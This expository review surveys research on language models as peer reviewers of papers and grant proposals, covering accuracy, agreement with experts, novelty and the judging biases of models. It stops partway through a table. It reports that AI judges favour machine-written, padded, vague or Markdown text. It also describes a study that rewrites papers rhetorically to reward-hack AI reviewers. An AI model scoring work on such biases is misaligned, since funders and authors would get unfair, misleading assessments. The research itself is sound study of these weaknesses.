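Models seem better at separating acceptable papers from poor ones than at recognising the best. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three then-current models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human scores between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks. This comparison favours the human scores, which helped decide which papers were chosen for talks. Funders looking for exceptional projects have to choose among the strongest grant applications, but human reviewers also agree least about these, so the best work may simply be hard to judge.

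### Whether the criticisms are correct

A score does little to show an author what is wrong with a paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, ran the most careful test of the criticisms themselves. They split the human and model reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 single criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publisher's site.

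| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human on the combined measure was statistically clear, while the other two models were level with the best human.

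These percentages favour short reviews. The prompt limited each model to five criticisms, whereas the human reviewers could list as many as they liked and often included small points. In absolute numbers, the best human reviewers produced 544 criticisms that passed all three tests and GPT-5.2 produced 259. Kim and colleagues think the limit handicapped the models, but it also excluded the kind of minor comments that lower a human reviewer's percentage. The prompt also required quotations supporting each point, which must have helped the models on the test of evidence.

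When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review in 49% of cases, which is probably the fairer summary. All 82 papers had been published, so the study includes no projects that reviewers had rejected.

The scientists' most frequent complaint, made 54 times, was that a model had criticised something that is normal in the field. In one case, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. A specialist explained that collaborations at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such material internal and that nobody expects authors to release it. The model had applied a sensible general standard to a field where it doesn't apply. In another 46 comments, scientists objected to demands that were too harsh or went beyond the scope of the paper. They most often praised the models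 for catching statistical and methodological problems and for reading the code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long.

Evidence from medicine is much thinner. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues compared human reviewers at the medical journal *The BMJ* with five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5. An experienced editor rated every review with the Review Quality Instrument, which has eight questions scored from 1 to 5. The models averaged higher than the human reviewers for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 to 2.70) and for useful comments on the writing and presentation (3.72 to 1.80). They also scored higher for constructiveness (4.00 to 3.00).

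The gaps are large, but these preliminary results come from one editor's ratings of 35 reviews of only five submissions. The statistical tests treat the reviews as independent, even though each paper has seven of them. Alahdab and colleagues planned to extend the study to 200 submissions at four journals and to add a second editor and the authors' own opinions.

Researchers who want larger samples usually have a model judge the reviews. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 rate reviews of ICLR papers on a seven-point scale, and it gave its own reviews an average of 6.7 and the human ones 3.5. The gap may partly reflect self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good text from other sources. The researchers also compared the content of the reviews. GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, compared with 11 for a human reviewer, and covered about half of the points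 that the human reviewers of an ICLR paper had made. But after the researchers corrected for the number of concerns, GPT-5 was roughly level with a single human reviewer.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also used a model as judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but gave it narrower tasks than an overall rating. They compared human reviews of 1,000 machine-learning papers with those of five specialised review systems from 2024 and 2025. The human reviewers supported their points slightly better. One system, DeepReview, gave more constructive advice, and another, Reviewer2, found 59% of the critical flaws, compared with 34% for the humans.

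The last figure warrants some caution. Nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws, so Phan and colleagues pooled the ones that human and model reviewers had raised and kept those that the judge accepted. A system that raises many points adds more flaws to the list and gets credit for finding them. No system matched the human reviewers on every measure.

### How alike model reviews are

Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews are by representing the wording and content of each one as a vector, or list of numbers. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Among reviews of different papers at ICLR 2026, the average similarity was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for all others. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

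It was much larger when the researchers generated the reviews themselves. For 60 papers, two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, and two model reviews 0.882. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. Real AI-generated reviews vary more than the simulated ones, probably because they come from many models and prompts.

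Vectors reflect style as well as substance, so two reviews could have similar vectors just because they share a tone. Kim and colleagues therefore compared individual criticisms. When they paired criticisms from two different models' reviews of the same paper, the two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time. For criticisms from two human reviewers, the figure was about 3%.

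Part of that sevenfold gap arises because the percentage depends on how many criticisms each reviewer makes. Two models with four criticisms each form 16 pairs of criticisms, and 21% of 16 is about three. Two human reviewers with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, and 3% of 81 is between two and three. The two models therefore share about as many points as the two humans, but those points make up most of a model's list and less than a third of a human's.

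A panel of both human and model reviewers avoids most of the repetition. When one human criticism was paired with one model criticism, the two matched about 5% of the time, so replacing one human reviewer with a model reduces the panel's variety only slightly. Replacing all the human reviewers reduces it more. Three models together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but they made only 46% of the same criticisms.

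Models do not necessarily agree as strongly about which papers deserve support. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between model scores, which is higher than the agreement between human reviewers at ICLR, but not by much. A paper that needs one unusually sympathetic reader probably has a somewhat worse chance with three models than with three people, though no result here measures how much worse.

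### What reviewers write about

If model reviewers favour safe work, their reviews may emphasise different qualities from human reviews. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, built a coding scheme to check this. They used nine sets of submission guidelines and earlier research on reviews to define two labels for every comment. The first is its target: the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiments, conclusions or the paper in general. The second is the aspect it addresses, either impact, novelty, clarity or validity, with another category for comments that stress none of these. "The baselines are missing" would be labelled experiment and validity.

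Two of the researchers labelled 327 strengths and weaknesses by hand. They checked that OpenAI's o3-mini agreed closely with their labels (0.85 for targets and 0.86 for aspects, where 1 is perfect), then had it label the rest. For the human reviews, they used meta-reviews, in which a senior organiser sums up the reviews and explains the decision. The sample was nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024. They left out accepted papers because the public versions already contained the authors' revisions.

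All eight models, which included GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, put more weight on technical validity than the human experts did. The models praised papers for novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, whereas the experts did so regularly. The models also seldom criticised a paper's treatment of prior research or praised its choice of problem. The pattern was much the same for small and large models, with or without special training in reasoning. All eight date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them.

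The choice of material exaggerates the contrast, because a meta-review of a rejected paper has to justify the rejection and "not novel enough" is a convenient reason. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary reviews of accepted and rejected papers and found that novelty made up less than 5% of the weaknesses for both human reviewers and GPT-5-mini. The human reviewers and the model differed in what they praised. Novelty made up 29% of the strengths listed by human reviewers and 17% of those listed by the model, while the rigor of the experiments made up 29% and 40%, respectively. The two studies also used different categories, since Zhu and colleagues counted missing related work under clarity of presentation.

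GPT-5-mini may mention novelty as often as human reviewers do, even though novelty makes up a smaller share of the strengths it lists, because its lists may be longer. Żurawicki and colleagues counted an average of 7.7 strengths in GPT-5 reviews and 3.7 in human ones. If GPT-5-mini listed as many strengths as GPT-5, 17% would be about 1.3 remarks on novelty per review, compared with 1.1 for the human reviewers.

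Other systems do not show the reluctance to criticise novelty that Shin and colleagues found. Novelty made up 13% of the human comments that Phan and colleagues analysed and between 11% and 23% of those from the five review systems. In the comparison of 300 ICLR 2026 papers, human and model reviewers both often questioned the novelty of the method. The reluctance may have faded with newer models, but nobody has repeated Shin and colleagues' coding on the same papers to check.

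The models' emphasis on experiments looks more stable. Fichtl and colleagues found that requests for clarification or rewording were more common in human reviews, while requests for further experiments or analyses were more common in model reviews. Such additions are easy to make when a project extends an established method with standard tests, but harder when the tests do not exist yet.

### Checking novelty against earlier work

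Reviewers need to know earlier work to judge a paper's novelty, and a search tool could find it for them. Phan and colleagues used one to check claims about novelty in reviews. Their program extracts each claim, searches an academic database for earlier papers on the topic, and has a model rate how well those papers support the claim, from −2 (contradicted) to +2 (fully supported). It then converts the average rating into a score between 0 and 1.

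The human reviewers scored 0.787. Four of the five systems scored within about 0.03 of that, and the fifth, SEA, scored 0.833. But SEA called the work novel in 79% of its statements about novelty, compared with 59% for the human reviewers, so it may mostly have been agreeing with the authors. DeepReview had the lowest score, 0.759, and was the most sceptical, calling the work novel in only 39% of such statements. The score measures whether the literature supports what a reviewer chose to say, not whether the reviewer was right about the paper.

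For both human and model reviewers, claims that a paper was not novel had much stronger support from earlier work than claims that it was. A reviewer can prove a lack of novelty by citing one predecessor but can't prove novelty with any single citation. A conference that rewarded reviewers for well-supported claims about novelty would therefore encourage them to say that papers are not new.

Search can also mislead a reviewer by turning up evidence that appeared only after the manuscript. In the study by Kim and colleagues, some models with web access used such evidence to back their criticisms. A reviewer that judges novelty against later work will find a paper less original than it was when it was written.

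### Writing about novelty and scoring it

The topics reviewers discuss are weak evidence of what they reward. Suppose a model ignores novelty and gives a 7 to each of two equally sound papers, one conventional and one novel. If human reviewers give the conventional paper a 6 and the novel one a 6.5, the model removes the novel paper's half-point advantage. The same model reviews would remove a half-point penalty if the human reviewers instead gave the novel paper a 5.5, as the novelty penalty in the medical-school grant competition would suggest.

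A model can also mark down novel work without mentioning novelty. An unfamiliar method often has fewer baselines and smaller experiments, and a reviewer who focuses on validity will lower the score for those. Conversely, a model that rarely criticises a lack of novelty may give incremental papers higher scores.

Verma and Landrum gave six models a standard questionnaire about personal values. All six models rated openness to change above average and conservation, which covers tradition and security, below average. Questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how a model will score a paper, so these results don't show that the models would be adventurous reviewers.

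GPT-5-mini's scores were closest to the human ones in areas such as reinforcement learning and applications, where, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a reviewer can check results against benchmarks. Its scores exceeded the human ones by a wider margin in theory, optimization and the social aspects of machine learning. A model that strongly favored measurable results should have been harder on those areas. GPT-5-mini may have rated the work's merits more highly than the human reviewers did, or it may only have found fewer faults in arguments that it could not check.

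## Model scores for grant proposals compared with expert scores

Conferences publish thousands of reviews, but funders keep applications and scores confidential, so few studies have tested model reviewers on proposals. The largest used records from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. UKRI was interested because applications to it had risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it awarded had halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

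### 2,267 applications to UK funders

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 2,267 applications from 2023. The applications came from four open calls, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI allowed access to the applications only inside a secure environment with no internet connection, so the researchers had to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. All are small or medium-sized models from 2025, well behind the leading models of late 2026.

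The models scored each application from 1 to 6. The longer of their two sets of instructions repeated UKRI's assessment criteria, which covered the project's vision and approach, the team, the costs and ethics, but the models saw only the sections on vision and approach. Each Gemma model scored an application up to ten times, using both sets of instructions and five wordings of the request, and the researchers averaged the scores.

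Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four models, did best. Its average score was 0.3 to 0.8 points above the human reviewers' average, depending on the call. Its scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 compared with about 0.8 for the reviewers. The researchers therefore judged it only on how it ranked the applications.

| Rank correlation (mean of four calls) | Reviewers | Panellists |
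|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B with the experts' average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B with one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

UKRI asks specialist reviewers about individual applications, and panellists later compare the shortlisted ones. Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as a choice between two applications. Choosing the one with the higher Gemma score would match the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

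### What averaging does to a correlation

Gemma's correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score looks slightly better than the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. But an average is an easier target than a single score, because it contains less of each reviewer's own quirks. If a model has a correlation m with each reviewer, and the reviewers have a correlation r with each other, its expected correlation with the average of k reviewers is

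m × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

For three reviewers, with m = 0.186 and r = 0.242, this gives 0.186 × 1.42 = 0.26, which is the correlation the researchers observed. A fourth human reviewer compared with the same average would have a correlation of 0.242 × 1.42 = 0.34. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.26 and 0.34, so Gemma was somewhat worse than a fourth human reviewer.

Averaging more runs of the model helped only a little: five runs gave a correlation of 0.24 and ten gave 0.26.

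Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one human reviewer at the first stage. The same figures give a rough estimate of how much accuracy would be lost. If the target is the average opinion of an unlimited number of reviewers, and the model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' own, the expected correlation with the target is 0.62 for two reviewers, 0.66 for two reviewers plus Gemma, and 0.70 for three reviewers. The model therefore adds about half the benefit of a third reviewer.

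The researchers also propose using Gemma for triage. If a funder rejected the fifth of applications that Gemma scores lowest, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, this would remove just under a third of the applications in the reviewers' own bottom fifth and about a tenth of those in their top fifth. Rejecting applications at random would remove a fifth of both groups. Using another human reviewer's scores instead of Gemma's would remove about 35% of the bottom fifth and 8% of the top fifth. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), which covers 959 proposals to a national programme, treats the loss of good proposals as the main danger of early screening. With a correlation of 0.26, a funder would have to accept a fair number of such losses or have people check the rejected applications.

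### Why panellists agree so much more

The gap between Gemma and the experts is much wider for panellists, who agreed with each other at 0.38 and with Gemma at 0.14. Much of this gap probably arises because panellists receive the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, while Gemma saw neither. Suppose each panellist's score is the sum of the reviewers' average and a private reading of the application, and that both parts vary equally. Two panellists' scores will then have a correlation of 0.5 even if their private readings are uncorrelated.

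Panellists also score many applications in the same call, which probably makes them use the scale more consistently. They score only shortlisted applications, which differ little and are therefore harder to rank from the text alone. Panellists can partly make up for this with the information they share.

The missing sections put Gemma at a disadvantage in both comparisons. Forscher and colleagues found that NIH reviewers agree most about the investigator, and Gemma's input left out the section on the team. A fairer test would give the model the whole application and, for the comparison with panellists, the reviews as well.

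Thelwall and colleagues did not measure how novel the applications were or how soon their benefits would come, so these correlations cannot show whether Gemma marked down speculative applications. They think human experts may be more open to work on an emerging problem, such as a new virus, and worry that relying on models alone could leave research less able to respond.

### Scores from titles and summaries

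*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) gives some idea of which parts of the text produce the correlation. The study used 142 applications from 1994 for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council, which are available because Swedish law gives the public access to official documents. Sandström and Thelwall scanned the applications, removed personal information, translated the Swedish ones into English and had several open-weight models score each one five times.

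The prompt called for separate scores from 0 to 4 for the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence. It included repeated reminders that the year was 1994, so that the models would not mark down ideas for being out of date. The prompt reserved the top score for research questions that were clear and original for their time.

Gemma 3 27B's scores again came closest to the experts', with a correlation of 0.33 when it was given only titles and summaries and 0.24 with the full text. Qwen 3's correlation was 0.25 either way. DeepSeek R1 and Magistral Small did a little worse with the full text. With so few applications, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the full text helped.

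Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are pattern-based guesses rather than meaningful evaluations. A summary gives the topic, the general approach and an impression of how well the applicant writes, but seldom enough detail to show whether the methods would work. Even the models' scores for the applicant's competence tended to correlate with the experts' scores, although the models had no personal information. The models may have used hints in the text about earlier work, or given higher competence scores to people who worked on popular subjects or wrote well.

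A less damning explanation is that the models may have used the full text when they had it but gained nothing from it, either because medium-sized models handle long documents poorly or because the scanned text had lost its figures. The human scores may also depend mostly on what is in the summary. Nobody asked the experts to score summaries alone, so we don't know whether they would have done worse.

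Two expert panels both scored 26 of the applications, and their scores had a correlation of 0.62, about twice Gemma's best figure, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.81. As in the UK, part of the difference arises because a panel's score already combines several opinions. The panels also knew who the applicants were, which can be useful in a small research community but can also bias the scores. Wennerås and Wold showed in 1997, using applications from this same competition, that women had to be considerably more productive than men to get comparable scores, so a model that reproduced the experts' ranking exactly would have reproduced that disadvantage.

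### Comparing proposals in pairs

When a model gives nearly every proposal the same score, one remedy is to have it choose between two at a time. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, using proposals to the Spallation Neutron Source, a US facility where outside researchers apply for instrument time. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, compare every pair of proposals in each round, for three instruments and up to 20 application rounds. A round with 40 proposals requires 780 comparisons.

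They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every proposal i a strength sᵢ and sets the chance that it beats proposal j at

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

A proposal with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. A program searches for the strengths that best fit all the results. The researchers estimate that the whole procedure costs several hundred times less than human review.

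The rank correlation with the human ranking was typically around 0.6, but varied between about 0.2 and 0.8 from round to round. That is far higher than in the UK or Sweden, but the method inflated it. Ding and colleagues broke ties in the human ranking with the model's ranking, and ties in the model's ranking with the human scores. If the reviewers had given every proposal the same score, this rule would have produced a perfect correlation. The size of the effect depends on the number of ties, which they do not report. They also show that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 in every round without the tenth of proposals with the largest disagreements, but leaving out disagreements will always raise a correlation.

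The task may also be easier. The proposals are two pages long and compete for the same instrument, and the prompt included an instruction to assume that facility staff had already checked feasibility, so the model mostly had to judge scientific merit. A speculative project might do better under these instructions than in an ordinary grant competition, where doubts about feasibility count against it, but the study did not test this.

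Neither the model's ranking nor the human reviewers' ranking was clearly better than chance at identifying the accepted proposals that later led to publications. On the measure the researchers used, a ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5 and a useful one would score higher. At one instrument the model scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47, and at another the model scored 0.54 and the reviewers 0.51. These scores support the researchers' conclusion that the model was no worse than the reviewers.

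### An Austrian scheme that asked for novelty

A direct test of the central question needs proposals with a measure of novelty, preferably from a funder that wants novel work. The Austrian Science Fund set up its Emerging Fields programme in 2022 for particularly original research that could change a field. Teams could request €3 million to €6 million. The first call drew 45 applications, according to *Accompanying process evaluation of FWF's Emerging Fields* (Kolarz, Vingre and colleagues, 2024). A jury of 16 international experts read three-page outlines, and 24 applications passed this stage, most on the jury's scores alone. At least three outside specialists then reviewed each full proposal. Ten teams presented their projects to the jury, and five received grants.

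The fund intended the first stage to reward novelty and the second to check scientific quality. *Inside the Funding Process* (Kolarz and Machado, 2025) tested whether the reviewers had followed this plan. It used GPT-4 to analyse 140 written reviews, 87 of outlines and 53 of full proposals. The model estimated how many words each review devoted to novelty, risk, scientific quality and the team. The topic with the most words received 3 points and the one with the fewest received 0.

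Novelty averaged 2.26 points in reviews of outlines and 1.25 in reviews of full proposals, while scientific quality rose from 0.61 to 2.19. The word counts were a model's estimates, but the researchers saw the same shift when they observed the fund's board meetings. Kolarz and Machado argue that reviewers of a short outline focus on the main idea because the outline has no room for details of method. If so, the length of the document partly determines what reviewers care about, and a model may judge a full proposal more conservatively than an outline. The Swedish comparison of summaries with full texts does not test this, because it measured only agreement with experts.

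Kolarz and colleagues also looked at whether the jury had selected for novelty. They calculated novelty from the text, using measures such as unusual combinations of concepts and of cited journals. By these measures, the outlines that passed the first stage were not significantly more or less novel than those that failed. Boudreau and colleagues had found a penalty for novelty at a US medical school, using a similar measure. The Austrian jury showed no such penalty, perhaps because the scheme had asked for novelty. With only 45 applications, nearly all of them unusual, a moderate effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

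### GPT-4o and the more novel proposals

Diogo Machado, one of the evaluators of Emerging Fields, later compared human and model selection in *Generative AI bias against scientific novelty* (2026). Liu and colleagues report its main result in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*: among 139 Austrian grant proposals, humans were more likely to select those that humans had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not.

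This is the most direct evidence so far that a model reviewer gives less support to novel proposals than human experts do. D, the model's response to a feature minus the human response, would be negative for novelty. But Liu and colleagues report only the direction of the result, not its size or the instructions given to GPT-4o. If the instructions did not mention that the funder wanted novel work, the model and the experts were judging the proposals by different criteria. A model that is no more likely to select novel proposals may also give novelty no weight, rather than penalise it.

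Liu and colleagues do not name the funding scheme either. The 139 proposals cannot all come from the first Emerging Fields call, which had 45 applications. Some may come from other calls, or the number may refer to review documents, since the first call produced about 139 of those. The number of independent proposals affects how small a preference the analysis could detect. Suppose half of 139 independent proposals were more novel than the rest, and the selectors chose half of all the proposals. The difference in selection rates between the more novel half and the rest would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the analysis might easily have missed a 10-point preference by GPT-4o for the novel proposals. With 45 independent applications, the margin would be about 29 points. A significant result for humans but not for the model also does not show that the two differ, which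 would require a separate test of the difference.

A more serious problem is that humans provided both the novelty ratings and the selections. If the same reviewers did both, a reviewer who liked a proposal may have called it novel for that reason. If a novelty rating were half real novelty and half general liking, and reviewers selected purely on liking, the ratings would correlate at 0.71 with the humans' preferences. If the model's preferences correlated at 0.19 with the humans', as Gemma's did with those of individual UK reviewers, they would correlate at only 0.13 with the novelty ratings. In a sample of 139, that is too small to distinguish from zero, so the published pattern would appear even if real novelty influenced neither the humans' preferences nor the model's.

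The Emerging Fields reviews show signs of such a halo. Kolarz and Machado found that reviewers were positive about novelty in about 70% of the reviews of successful outlines and 30% of those of unsuccessful ones. But reviewers were also more positive about everything else in the successful outlines, and the gap for scientific quality (67% to 24%) was slightly larger. The measures calculated from the text showed no difference in novelty between the two groups, but they are crude, and experts may recognise originality that a count of unusual combinations misses. Novelty ratings from separate experts who did not know the funding decisions would help settle whether a halo explains the reviewers' comments on novelty.

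GPT-4o is also an old model. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) has results for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. It compares proposals that people developed with an AI assistant to those they developed with another person. A human panel scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.19 points higher for novelty, and GPT-4.1 scored them 0.29 points higher. Both scored them lower for feasibility, but the gap was larger for the human panel. So GPT-4.1 credited novelty at least as readily as the humans did, and it was more lenient about feasibility.

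That comparison is also flawed, because GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals higher across the board. Averaged over all criteria, its scores were 0.29 points above the human panel's for those proposals and 0.16 points above for the others. The difference of 0.13 is about the same as the extra 0.10 points it gave for novelty. The way the proposals were written may have affected GPT-4.1's scores.

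### Frontier models and machine-written plans

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on proposals with different plans for the same research ideas. Experts provided a title, background and goal for each of eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc wrote a one-page plan, as did each of three models from 2024 and 2025. Four physicists and two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

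The physicists gave the human and machine-written plans the same average, 3.5. Claude gave the human plans 3.6 and the machine-written ones 4.5, and ChatGPT gave them 3.5 and 4.4. The models showed no general score inflation, since they scored the human plans almost exactly as the physicists did. They were generous only to machine-written text. The table gives the average score of the machine-written plans minus that of the human ones:

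| Criterion | Physicists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Suitability of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |

The models' preference for the machine-written plans was strongest on clarity and the listing of resources, which a reader can check from the page. It was weaker but still clear on the methods and the timeline, which take knowledge of the field to judge. This fits the idea that models give higher scores to work that is easy to read and check, though a general bias toward machine-written prose would also raise scores on every criterion.

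The reviewers' comments suggest that the models may have rewarded plans for matching the scoring guide. Both the physicists and the models took a uniform five-step structure and round-number timelines as signs that a machine had written the plan. The physicists also mentioned irrelevant tools, unrealistic timelines and plans that looked too clean, while the models mentioned exhaustive lists of tools and a standard step for managing risk. The guide reserved its top marks for coherent phases, precisely specified resources and clearly addressed risks, so a model that applied it literally would give such a plan high marks even if the details were generic.

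Both models also always guessed correctly which plans were machine-written. That does not seem to explain the preference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 67% of the machine-written plans and still scored them half a point higher than the human ones. A version of the OpenAI model that scored the plans before guessing their origin also showed the full one-point gap. The models did not favour plans written by their own developer's models, so this is self-preference only in the broad sense of preferring machine-written text. *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (2024) had found a similar slight preference in older versions of ChatGPT, which tended to give higher grades to telescope proposals that ChatGPT had revised.

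The size of the gap is uncertain because the study covered eight projects and used four physicists, who were also its co-authors. The human plans also varied in the effort put into them, and in three projects the physicists themselves preferred the machine-written versions. Liu and colleagues kept the ideas fixed and did not have their novelty scored, so the result concerns how a plan is written. In a real competition, an applicant with an unusual idea and a rough plan would still lose ground to one with a conventional project and a complete list of tools, milestones and risks.

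## Experiments that change the text and keep the research the same

Good research and good writing often go together, so you can't tell from the scores of real papers and proposals which of the two a reviewer rewarded. An experimenter can separate them by writing two versions of one document. For example, both versions might contain the same table of results, with the text "our method beats the strongest earlier method on four of five tests" in one and "the table gives results for five tests" in the other. If nothing else differs, a consistent difference between the scores measures how sensitive the reviewer is to wording.

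Rewriting usually changes more than the experimenter intended. A language model that makes a paper bolder may also fix its grammar, and the better grammar may raise the score. Some researchers therefore rewrite the text in two opposite directions and compare the new versions with each other. Scores also vary by chance. A paper with an unusually low score was probably unlucky, so its next score will tend to be higher even if nobody has changed a word.

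An experiment can show that models respond more strongly than people to changes in the text only if it also collects human scores for both versions. Few experiments have done so.

### Biases of model judges

Much of the evidence on biases comes from models that judge chatbot answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the suspected advantage, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always chose the answer with the suspected advantage.

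Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, usually the first. One test for it shows a judge two copies of the same answer and checks whether it picks the first. None of the five models scored above 0.04 on this test, which is encouraging for methods that compare proposals in pairs, as Ding and colleagues did at the US neutron facility. Identical answers are an easy test, though, and Soumik cites another 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges tended to always choose the first answer.

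Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text is padding. In one test, the padded answers were about 2.8 times as long as the originals. A separate test compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a way of marking headings, bold text and lists.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
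| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones. Claude's preference was a net six of 50 pairs, so it could be chance, but the preferences of Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too large to be chance. When Soumik removed real content by cutting answers short, all five models preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

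Every model except GPT-4o chose the Markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. These models might also favor a grant proposal with headings and a bulleted list of milestones, although nobody tested that here.

Liu and colleagues tested physics proposals and found that models from 2026 favoured the machine-written plans, while the physicists did not. This is an example of self-preference in its broad sense.

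### Concrete detail and vague breadth

Of these biases, concreteness bias most closely matches the claim that model reviewers reward quantified work. A reviewer with this bias gives a proposal credit for promising a 37.2% reduction in errors without checking where the figure comes from. If models generally judged this way, they would favor applicants with conventional projects, who can usually supply more figures.

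But some evidence suggests that models reward the opposite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen the feature. They then had it rewrite the result without the feature, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority opinion with the models' choices.

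Vagueness here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces abdominal fat and through that the risk of diabetes, while a vague answer lists weight, health and well-being without explaining any of them. Most of the test questions for vagueness came from researchers and were about the science of language processing, where a specific answer should easily beat a vague one.

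The models chose the vague answers much more often than people did. For the three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), vagueness and length produced the largest disagreements with human opinion. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models, programs that predict which answer people will prefer and that developers use to train chatbots. These disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. Further training on examples that penalised vagueness reduced the disagreement by about 23 percentage points.

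A judge can prefer vague answers and also have a concreteness bias. A list of broad claims seems to cover more ground and a precise figure seems rigorous, so a judge that checks neither will credit both. The researchers also suggest that training penalises vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Such a judge might therefore favour a speculative proposal full of sweeping promises over a careful one that makes a single uncertain claim. However, the experiments tested short answers to questions, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

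### Rewriting papers in opposite directions

The largest controlled experiment on research papers is *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (August 2026). It used 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in two opposite directions on each of six aspects of its presentation, which made 24 new versions of each paper. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the originals and the new versions.

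The table gives the average change from the score of the original paper, on ICLR's ten-point scale.

| Aspect of the text | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
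| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
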